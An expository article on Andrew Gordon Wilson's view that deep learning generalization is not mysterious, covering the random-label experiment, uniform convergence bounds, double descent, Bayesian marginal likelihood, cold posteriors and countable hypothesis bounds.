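# Andrew Gordon Wilson's view that deep learning generalization is not mysterious

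## The 2016 experiment that made generalization look mysterious

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a professor of machine learning at New York University, holds that the success of large neural networks on new data is less mysterious than much of the field believes, and that other kinds of statistical model behave the same way. A model *generalizes* when it performs well on new data from the same source as its training data. Neural networks often generalize despite being *overparametrized*, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Older theory gave reasons to expect the opposite. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, explained this behaviour using Bayesian probability. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, went further and argued that decades-old mathematical guarantees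 already describe this behaviour, so that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, or that he was the first to notice the same effects in simpler models.

The quoted words are a reply to the title of a 2016 paper whose experiment cast doubt on the usual explanation of why learning from data works.

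### Training error, true error and overfitting

A learning algorithm receives $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$, and picks a function $h$ from a *hypothesis space* $\mathcal{H}$, the set of all functions the model can represent. A loss $\ell$ scores each prediction. The *training error* is the average loss on the examples at hand, and the *true error* is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source:

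$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i), \qquad R(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

Training lowers $\hat{R}$, but the user wants a low $R$, which we can't compute directly because we don't have the full data distribution.

A small example shows how much training error and error on new data can differ. Suppose $y$ equals $x$ plus or minus a measurement error of 0.5, and the training inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have outputs 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The best straight line is $y = 0.3 + 0.8x$, with a mean squared training error of 0.2. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients, enough to pass through all four points, so its training error is zero. At the new input $x = 4$, where the correct value is 4, the line gives 3.5 and the cubic gives −3.5, because the cubic has fitted the measurement errors along with the rule. This combination of low training error and poor performance on new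 data is called *overfitting*.

The traditional advice was therefore to choose a hypothesis space large enough to fit the pattern but too small to fit the noise. Wilson cites a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly.

### How theory measured the capacity to fit

Learning theory turned this advice into theorems by measuring how much a hypothesis space can fit. One such measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis: the largest number of points to which functions in the space can give every possible yes-or-no labelling. A straight line can split three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided they do not lie in a row, but it can never split four points in all sixteen, so straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. In a tutorial, Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double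 Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, state the guarantee that follows for a space with VC dimension $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} |\hat{R}(h) - R(h)| \le 4\sqrt{\frac{V \log(n+1)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the largest gap between training and true error for any hypothesis in the space, averaged over training sets. Such results are called *uniform convergence* bounds because they cover every hypothesis at once. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the inequality is informative only when its right side is below 1. With 50,000 examples, that requires a VC dimension under about 290. If the space can fit every labelling of the training points, $V$ is at least $n$ and the right side comes to about 13. Such a bound is called *vacuous* because it adds nothing to the fact that error rates can't exceed 1.

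*Rademacher complexity* measures the ability to fit noise directly. Give each training input a sign $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1, by the toss of a coin, find the function in the space whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average over many rounds of tossing:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\, \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}.$$

For functions with outputs of +1 and −1, a Rademacher complexity near 0 means that no function in the space typically fits random labels much better than chance, so a low training error is good evidence of a real pattern. A value of 1 means that for every possible labeling of the data, some function in the space fits it perfectly. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity add a multiple of it to the training error, and at 1 they too allow an error rate of 100%.

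Neither definition involves the true labels. The experiment of 2016 turned on that fact.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image-recognition networks on real data and then on a copy with randomly chosen labels. The labels in the copy had no relation to the pictures, so a network could learn nothing from it that would help classify new pictures. With the training settings unchanged, the networks still fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Training took longer only by a small constant factor, though the researchers had expected it to stall or at least slow down a great deal.

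| Network on CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels, regularizers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularizers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
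| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

When trained on the true labels without regularizers, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracies ranged from about 50% to 86%. Training error therefore can't be used to tell which network is better.

Results were similar on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set, where guessing yields 0.1%. On the true labels, again with no regularizers, it scored 99.53% in training and 59.80% on the test set. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the CIFAR-10 pictures with random pixels. The networks fitted those too, and started fitting them sooner than they did random labels, perhaps because pictures of pure noise differ more from one another than photographs of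 the same kind of object do.

In another series of runs, they corrupted only a share of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted the entire training set, including the wrong labels, while the test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At moderate levels of corruption, a network fitted many wrong labels exactly and still classified many new pictures correctly. This is called *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits, or can fit, its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still generalizes well on structured data. The term "benign" is slightly too generous, since each increase in noise did some harm.

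One obvious possible explanation was regularization, a family of methods that steer training towards simpler solutions. The table shows the effect of two of them on CIFAR-10: weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures (the fully connected networks had weight decay only). Without them, test accuracy fell by about three points for Inception and about five for AlexNet. On ImageNet, where the methods also included dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, removing them all lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still about six hundred times better than chance. Regularization also didn't stop the networks from fitting noise. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge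 on random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization may help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for generalization.

### What the result ruled out

A bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends on the hypothesis space and the inputs, but not on the labels, must be the same for random and true labels. Inception's gap is 90 percentage points on random labels, so the bound cannot be much below 90 points on true labels, where the gap is 14. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both yield bounds of this kind. So does *uniform stability*, a measure of how sensitive a training algorithm is to the replacement of a single example, because it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on how the labels were generated.

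Zhang and colleagues backed the experiment with a theorem that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 pictures, that is 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network had sixteen times as many.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, and credits the 2016 experiment with sharpening it. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective, there was cautious optimism early in 2016 that researchers would soon find the sense in which networks are simple and derive useful bounds from it. The retrospective concedes that its title exaggerates. The experiment defeats measures that depend only on the hypothesis space and on properties of the algorithm that don't depend on the labels.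 It does not defeat measures that depend on the particular function a network learns, such as the PAC-Bayes and countable hypothesis bounds central to Wilson's later arguments. *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) drew a broader lesson from the experiment, that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

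The 2016 paper concluded by arguing that the field had yet to find "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson reads the paper as presenting benign overfitting as peculiar to neural networks, which is not quite fair. In one section, linear models with a Gaussian kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between pictures, are fitted exactly to the training labels with no regularization. Their test error on the handwritten digits in MNIST was only 1.2%, and the paper notes that the source of generalization is not necessarily easy to understand for linear models either. The same section tested whether the missing measure of simplicity could be a solution's norm, which is roughly the size of its coefficients. Gradient descent on a linear model tends to find the solution with the smallest norm among all those that fit the data exactly. But when preprocessing the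 digits halved the test error to 0.6%, the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) turned the experiment into a test for any proposed measure of generalization. The test compares the measure's value for a network trained on natural data with its value for one trained on randomized data. If the values agree, the measure cannot be a good one, because it fails to separate a case where generalization is possible from one where it is not. A measure could pass this test and still explain very little. The 2021 version's conclusion no longer contains the sentence about a precise formal measure, but in a new survey section the researchers still call a full mathematical account "challenging". That section has only one sentence on PAC-Bayes bounds, and Wilson emphasizes this lack of coverage.

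### Double descent

Another anomaly appeared soon afterwards. If the traditional advice is right, test error should follow a U-shaped curve as model size increases, falling while the model captures more of the pattern and rising once it starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues kept enlarging their models past the point where training error reaches zero. Test error peaked at about that point and then fell again, often below the bottom of the U. This pattern, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, is called *double descent*. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) credits Belkin and colleagues with the term, and their paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019, made the curve famous.

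Their clearest case is a linear model on random features, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. With 10,000 features, the model could just fit the training set but had no predictive ability. As features were added, its predictions improved until they beat those of the best smaller model. For a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, one for each pairing of example and class. A network that size has only about fifty hidden units. Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in random forests, which are averages of many decision trees, not neural networks. They attributed the second descent to a preference for smooth functions, since a larger function space contains more of them. Wilson would adopt a similar idea.

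In the experiments of *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), error most often fell without a peak as networks grew, and double descent appeared when the training set contained wrong labels.

Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked the curve because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, and because regularization or early stopping flattens the peak. But some researchers had seen it, as Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues showed the peak experimentally for linear classifiers. Their plots had the number of examples on the horizontal axis instead of the number of parameters, but this difference is minor because the ratio between the two is what matters. Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that, in certain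 settings, performance improves immediately on moving away from the point where the two numbers are equal. In 2000, Duin published curves on real data much like those Belkin and colleagues published in 2019. Loog and colleagues grant that the newer work goes significantly further, to two-layer networks and random forests.

### The Bayesians who expected large models to work

Bayesian researchers had been fitting models with more parameters than data points since the 1990s. They start with a *prior*, a weighting of the possible parameter settings chosen before seeing the training data, and then average the predictions of all settings, weighting each by its prior and by how well it fits the data. In the four-point example, the cubic that passes through every point is one of infinitely many settings. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cubic makes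 the data only about five times as probable as the line does, so a prior that favors nearly straight curves by more than that outweighs the better fit, regardless of how many coefficients the model has.

Wilson quotes David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that it was "now common practice for Bayesians" to use models with more parameters than data points. As Wilson and Izmailov recount, Radford Neal showed in 1996 that as the number of hidden units in a Bayesian network with one hidden layer grows to infinity, the network becomes a *Gaussian process*, a model that places a prior directly on functions. This model effectively has infinitely many parameters, but its predictions are often very simple.

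Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000) stated this most explicitly in *Occam's Razor*. They observed that Bayesian methods sometimes favour small models and sometimes do well with very large ones. They argued that these findings are consistent if we measure the complexity of the functions and not "of the machinery used to implement them". In one example, the model was a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with a prior that kept the coefficients of the higher frequencies close to zero. The *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model sampled from its prior would generate the training data, was higher for versions with many waves.

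This work makes overparametrization itself much less surprising, but it does not by itself explain why the networks of 2016 generalized. Those networks had no explicit prior, and gradient descent found a single setting of the parameters rather than averaging over many. To extend the Bayesian explanation to them, someone had to show that an ordinary neural network is already biased towards the right sort of function before training.

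## The 2020 paper: what a model can fit and what it favours

Wilson and Izmailov approached this task by studying untrained networks with random weights. They first defined what it means for such a network to favour some data over others.

### Support and inductive bias

The marginal likelihood of a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ under a model $\mathcal{M}$ averages the probability of the data over weights $w$ drawn from the prior $p(w)$:

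$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M}, w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

Wilson and Izmailov use this quantity to define two properties of a model. A model's *support* is the range of datasets for which the quantity is above zero, meaning all the datasets the model can fit. Its *inductive bias* is how it divides probability among those datasets. They argue that generalization depends largely on these two properties. A good model has wide support, which includes even pure noise, and puts most of its probability on the kind of data it will be used on.

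A model can't give high probability to everything, because the probabilities must add up to 1. For example, two pictures of cats and two of dogs, each with a yes-or-no label, can be labelled in sixteen ways. A very rigid model might produce only two of these labellings, both wrong, and give each a probability of 1/2. A flexible model that favours none of them gives each of the sixteen a probability of 1/16. A third model gives 0.2 to each of the four labellings in which both cats have the same label and both dogs have the same label, and divides the remaining 0.2 among the other twelve. The correct labelling has a probability of 0 under the first model, about 0.06 under the second and 0.2 under the third. The third model could still fit any of the sixteen.

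Wilson and Izmailov compare three types of model in this way. A linear model is rigid. A very large fully connected network can fit almost anything but spreads its probability too evenly to suit images. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, is also very flexible but favours labellings that respect the structure of images. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity roughly measure only what a model can fit, so they can't distinguish the last two models.

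The number of parameters measures neither property. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) gives the extreme example of a model that predicts the sum of its parameters. Even with a million parameters, it can only predict a constant. Wilson and Izmailov consider fitting a straight line, a cubic or a polynomial of degree 10,000 to a chart of monthly airline passengers. Most audiences choose one of the first two for fear of overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov prefer the third, because it contains the other two and some setting of its coefficients describes the data better than either. This choice is only safe with a prior that makes reasonable curves likely.

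### What untrained networks favour

For neural networks, Wilson and Izmailov used a simple prior, in which every weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve. They argue that the architecture turns this into a useful prior over functions. To test this, they drew 100 random sets of weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and recorded one of its outputs for 1,000 handwritten digits. Across the draws, the outputs for two pictures of the same digit were more strongly correlated than those for pictures of different digits, at all three prior widths they tried. But pictures of the same digit also resemble each other pixel by pixel, so this result doesn't isolate the network's contribution.

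Another test compared a random network with a linear model and a Gaussian process. They damaged 100 CIFAR-10 photographs in 17 ways, such as blurring or shifting them, and measured how well each model's output for the damaged copy correlated with its output for the original. The correlation fell more slowly for the network than for the other two models on all but four kinds of damage. The exceptions (saturation, snow, fog and brightness) mostly change the picture's colours or brightness. There was already a hint of this in the 2016 paper, where passing CIFAR-10 pictures through an untrained convolutional network greatly improved a simple classifier. So the architecture supplies some of the right preferences before training, although none of these tests measures how much of a trained network's accuracy comes from them.

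### The Gaussian process replication

If support and inductive bias explain the random-label experiment, other models with the same two properties should behave in the same way. Wilson and Izmailov repeated the experiment with a Gaussian process in which the function values at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have the covariance

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Nearby inputs therefore tend to have similar outputs, and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how far this similarity extends. Typical functions under this prior are smooth, but the prior assigns nonzero density to every possible set of outputs.

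On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the Gaussian process reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy, about the level of guessing. With the true labels, it reached 72.8% training accuracy and 54.3% test accuracy. According to the appendix, Wilson and Izmailov trained ten classifiers, one per class, to save computation. They trained each on the 5,000 pictures of its own class and 10,000 from the other nine, then assigned each picture to the class whose classifier gave the highest confidence.

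They describe the 2016 behaviour as "exactly reproduced", which is too strong, because the Gaussian process, unlike the networks of 2016, got more than a quarter of the true training labels wrong. They don't explain this. The subsampling may be responsible, since each classifier trained on less than a third of the pictures. In 2025 Wilson again claimed an exact match, describing a Gaussian process fitted "with no training error", which agrees with the 2020 figures only for random labels.

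The experiment does show that a model other than a neural network can memorize random labels and still do far better than chance when trained on real ones. The Gaussian-kernel models in the 2016 paper had already fit the true labels perfectly, a case this experiment didn't cover. One of them scored 54% on the CIFAR-10 test set, almost the same as Wilson and Izmailov's Gaussian process.

### Marginal likelihood and label noise

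The theory also predicts that a model able to fit random labels should still give them a lower marginal likelihood than true ones. Wilson and Izmailov tested this on CIFAR-10 by corrupting a growing share of the labels. They estimated the marginal likelihood for a Gaussian process on two classes and for a PreResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on all ten. In both cases it fell as the corruption increased. These estimates are approximate because the marginal likelihood is too hard to compute exactly for either model.

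A rough formula in Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, helps to explain the fall:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M}) \approx p(\mathcal{D}\mid\hat{w},\mathcal{M}) \times \frac{\sigma_{w\mid\mathcal{D}}}{\sigma_w}.$$

The first factor is how well the best weights $\hat{w}$ fit the data. The second, the *Occam factor*, is the width of the range of weights that remain plausible after training, divided by the width of the prior. If a network fits real and random labels equally well, the first factor is about the same for both. Random labels require a more exact setting of the weights, so their Occam factor is smaller.

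This makes marginal likelihood look like the measure of simplicity that the 2016 paper asked for. Lotfi and colleagues, who include both Wilson and Izmailov, showed that it is not a reliable guide to which trained model will generalize best. Their argument rests on another way of writing it, as a product of predictions made one example at a time:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\mathcal{D}_i \mid \mathcal{D}_{<i}, \mathcal{M}).$$

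Early predictions, made with almost no data, count as much towards the marginal likelihood as late ones. Suppose model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on each of ten examples. Model B gives it 0.1 on the first two and 0.95 on the remaining eight. A's marginal likelihood is $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$ and B's is $0.1^2 \times 0.95^8 \approx 0.007$. A's is about 16 times higher, but B is the better model to use on the eleventh example.

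Lotfi and colleagues found that marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalization across network architectures. They also found that the Laplace approximation, which was used for the 2020 PreResNet-20 estimate, is poorly suited to choosing architectures in modern deep learning. As a partial remedy, they proposed the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which leaves out the early terms of the product. In the example, dropping the first two terms gives A about 0.17 and B about 0.66.

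The criticism concerns comparisons of different models on one dataset, so it mostly doesn't affect the noise result, which compares different labels under one model. It is a bigger problem for the comparison of the three types of model. A convolutional network may well have the highest marginal likelihood on pictures, but that alone would not show that it generalizes best after training, because its predictions also depend on how quickly the data rule out its bad solutions. Wilson still cited the noise result in 2025, mainly for its connection to PAC-Bayes bounds.

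### Why test error falls a second time

Double descent is awkward for the claim that large models are safe, since for a while a larger model does worse. A linear model shows why the error rises and why it then falls. Let $X$ be a table of $n$ examples with $d$ features each, and look for weights $w$ such that $Xw = y$. With fewer features than examples, there is usually no perfect fit. When $d = n$ there is usually exactly one, and the model must accept it however extreme its weights are. With $d > n$ there are infinitely many, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm:

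$$w^* = X^{+}y = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Here $X^{+}$ is the *pseudoinverse* of $X$, and the second form holds when no example is a linear combination of the others. (The 2025 paper prints $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, which does not apply here, because $X^\top X$ has no inverse when $d > n$.)

Suppose a linear model has one training example with output 1, and its only feature is a noisy measurement of that output, 0.1. The model needs a weight of 10 to fit the example perfectly. For a new example whose output and feature are both 1, it then predicts 10. Now add a second measurement, which is 1 on the training example. Many pairs of weights fit perfectly, and the pair with the smallest norm is about 0.10 and 0.99. If both features of the new example are 1, the prediction is 1.09. The larger model still fits the training data perfectly, but it doesn't depend only on the bad measurement.

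Adding a feature can never increase the smallest norm, because the old solution, with a weight of zero on the new feature, still fits. Even features that are pure noise can help. Maddox and colleagues generated 200 examples with 20 informative features and a growing number of noise features, and found a pronounced double descent. When the total number of features $k$ is much larger than 200, the noise features add roughly $(k - 20)I$ to the informative part of $XX^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The weights on the informative features are then close to those of *ridge regression*, a standard method that penalizes large weights, with a penalty of about $k - 20$. The noise features therefore act as an implicit regularizer, though far too many of them would shrink the useful weights to almost nothing.

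For neural networks, Maddox and colleagues used *effective dimensionality*, a measure that David MacKay had applied to Bayesian networks in 1992. It starts from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ say how sharply the loss curves in different directions:

$$N_{\text{eff}}(H, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}.$$

A direction with an eigenvalue much larger than the constant $z$ adds about 1 to the sum, and a flat direction adds about 0. If $z = 1$ and the eigenvalues are 100, 10 and 0.01, the sum is about 1.9, so the data effectively determine two of the three directions.

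In a network with 2,181 parameters, Maddox and colleagues shifted the trained weights by about half their total norm along the 500 flattest directions, and the network still labelled every point as before. A shift about 100 times smaller along the three steepest directions visibly changed its decisions. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, at different widths on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph. Once the training loss was near zero, wider networks had lower effective dimensionality. This measure, computed from the training data alone, closely tracked the test loss through the second descent. They attribute this to flat solutions taking up a growing share of the parameter space as a network widens, which makes them easier to find during training.

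The evidence for this is a correlation between effective dimensionality and test loss, which holds only among networks that already fit the training data. Rewriting the same network with differently scaled weights can also change its effective dimensionality. The evidence is less convincing for linear models. Adding a feature never lowers the non-zero eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, so the effective dimensionality can't fall if $z$ is fixed. The fall that Maddox and colleagues plot for their linear model must therefore depend on some rescaling, and the shrinking norm is a safer explanation in that case.

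### Averaging removes the peak

Wilson and Izmailov's theory goes further and predicts no peak for a model that has a reasonable prior and averages over its possible weights. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for a large network, so they approximated it. An earlier method, SWAG, fits a bell-shaped distribution around one trained solution and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. Their new method, MultiSWAG, does this around several solutions, each from a separate training run.

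They tested SWAG and MultiSWAG on ResNet-18 networks of varying width, using CIFAR-100. Ordinary training produced double descent, most clearly when they had shuffled some of the labels. SWAG reduced the peak in test error, and MultiSWAG removed it. Even with 20% of the labels shuffled, MultiSWAG's test error fell steadily as the networks grew. In that test, MultiSWAG averaged 200 networks, 20 from each of ten training runs. The error also fell with each increase in the number of runs.

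The prediction succeeded, but the result also has a less Bayesian explanation. Near the peak, the solution depends heavily on chance variation in the training data and starting weights. Averaging over many runs cancels part of that variation, whether or not it approximates a Bayesian calculation. Wilson and Izmailov also note that carefully tuned weight penalties can reduce double descent without averaging.

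### The dispute over cold posteriors

If Bayesian averaging is the right way to think about neural networks, then doing it properly ought to give good predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it did not. They sampled weights from the *posterior*, the distribution over weights once the data are taken into account, and varied a temperature $T$:

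$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{U(w)}{T}\right), \qquad U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) - \log p(w).$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the true posterior. A lower temperature gives a *cold posterior*, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights as if the dataset contained $1/T$ copies of every example. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the true posterior predicted worse than a single network trained normally, while temperatures below 1/10 did much better. A network that classified film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

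Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the reason cold posteriors did better. When they drew random weights from it for the ResNet-20, a typical draw put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which doesn't seem like a helpful inductive bias. Changing the width of the prior didn't remove the advantage of cold posteriors.

Wilson and Izmailov replied that every model is *misspecified*, meaning its assumptions don't quite match reality, and that adjusting the temperature is a reasonable way to allow for this. They would have been surprised if $T = 1$ had been the best setting. They traced the prior's preference for a few classes to the scale of the outputs. A narrower prior removed it, and even with the wide prior a small amount of data corrected it. They thought it mattered more which pictures the network treats as similar.

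Wilson and Izmailov also argued that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood, $p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}$. Wenzel and colleagues showed that this fails for classifiers, the kind of network in dispute. Setting $T = 1/2$ squares the probabilities, which then no longer add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82, while 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 each, which sum to 0.5. The correction needed to restore a total of 1 therefore depends on the weights, and it changes the posterior. The argument does hold for Wilson and Izmailov's own example, a regression with bell-shaped noise of fixed width, because there the correction is the same for all weights.

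The misspecification defence is hard to refute because it would explain almost any best temperature. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which Wilson co-wrote, provided better evidence. The team used 512 specialized processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very accurate sampling method that could require tens of thousands of passes through the training data for a single sample. At $T = 1$, Bayesian networks outperformed ordinary training, and cooling was not needed for near-optimal results. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artifact of data augmentation. Performance also depended little on the width of the prior, which supports the 2020 reply on that point.

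Wenzel and colleagues' own data partly support this. When they removed augmentation and batch normalization, a technique that makes the output for one picture depend on others in the same batch, the best cold posterior scored 87.8% and the true posterior 87.1%. But augmentation can't explain their result on film reviews, where they used none. Researchers kept debating the causes in papers such as *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) and *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024). The 2021 result removes the most damaging reading of the original finding, that proper Bayesian averaging makes neural networks worse. It also makes the 2020 defence look partly unnecessary, since $T = 1$, which Wilson and Izmailov had not expected to be the best setting, worked well.

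## The 2025 paper: soft preferences and bounds on error

The central bounds in Wilson's 2025 paper apply to a single network trained in the ordinary way, so the paper doesn't depend on who was right about Bayesian averaging. Wilson limits his claim to benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparametrized models. He lists other properties of neural networks that he still considers distinctive or poorly understood.

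### Preferences instead of restrictions

One way to prevent overfitting is to remove solutions from the hypothesis space. Convolutional networks do this by omitting most of a fully connected network's connections and forcing many of the others to share weights.

Wilson recommends a *soft inductive bias* instead, which is a preference among solutions that rules none of them out. A soft version of the convolutional network would keep every connection, but penalize large weights on the connections that a convolutional network lacks and differences between the weights that it would share. Wilson and two colleagues built a more practical version in 2021. By his account, it often matched a network with a built-in symmetry when the data had exactly that symmetry, and did much better when the data had it only approximately or not at all.

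His main example is a polynomial of high order $J$, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term:

$$f(x,w) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j, \qquad \mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y\mid f(x,w)) + \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the polynomial fits the data, and the second is the penalty. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on $x$ and 1,024 if it is on $x^{10}$, so the model uses high-order terms only where they greatly improve the fit.

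Wilson writes that if the data lie on a straight line, this model will fit the line, because the line fits perfectly and has the lowest penalty. This is only approximately true. For example, if the data are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the polynomial has order 2, every perfect fit has the form $w_1 x + w_2 x^2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. With $\gamma = 2$, the one with the lowest penalty is $\frac{2}{3}x + \frac{1}{3}x^2$, which predicts 2.67 at $x = 2$, where the line gives 2. With $\gamma = 100$, the fit with the lowest penalty predicts 2.02. The model comes close to the line only if the preference for simplicity is strong or the data are plentiful.

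Wilson reproduced benign overfitting with a polynomial of order 150 and $\gamma = 2$. The model described two smooth curves reasonably well and fitted pure noise perfectly. In another test, he compared a 2nd-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order polynomial and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of $0.01^2 j^2 w_j^2$ on each term. This penalty grows much more slowly than the one above, but is still 225 times as large on $x^{15}$ as on $x$. The data came from a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial or a cosine wave, with 10 to 100 training examples, and he repeated each fit 100 times. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the other two on every problem and at every training size. But the other two were easy to beat, because the 2nd-order polynomial can't represent two of the three sources and the ordinary 15th-order one has 16 coefficients to set from as few as ten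 examples. The comparison also leaves out the usual remedy of choosing the order by testing on held-out data.

Wilson also uses the polynomial to dispute a result in Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), where the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate order, as the traditional advice would suggest. Wilson attributes this to the prior, which had the same width for every coefficient and so made a high-order polynomial unlikely to generate realistic data. With a prior that narrows as the order rises, the marginal likelihood could have favoured an arbitrarily high order.

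### A bound with a different allowance for each hypothesis

The polynomial shows that a very flexible model can generalize, but gives no guarantee for any particular network. For that, Wilson turns to the *countable hypothesis bound*, whose basic form dates from the 1980s. Suppose the loss always lies in an interval of width $\Delta$, and give each hypothesis $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$ that doesn't depend on the training data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ independent training examples, every hypothesis satisfies

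$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}.$$

The proof is short. For a hypothesis picked before seeing the data, the training error is an average of $n$ independent losses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance that the true error exceeds it by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(R(h) \ge \hat{R}(h) + t\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

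This doesn't yet apply to a trained network. Training picks a hypothesis because it does well on these particular examples, so its training error may be misleadingly low. The proof therefore has to cover every hypothesis that training might pick. It gives each one its own allowance $t(h)$, set so that the chance of exceeding it is at most $P(h)\delta$:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\,t(h)^2}{\Delta^2}\right) = P(h)\,\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t(h) = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}.$$

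The last step uses the *union bound*, the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Here the sum is $\sum_h P(h)\delta \le \delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, no hypothesis exceeds its allowance, including the one training picked.

The VC bound also covers every hypothesis at once, but its allowance is the same for all of them and must be large if the space can fit noise. In the bound described here, a likely hypothesis has a small allowance even if the space contains billions of unlikely ones.

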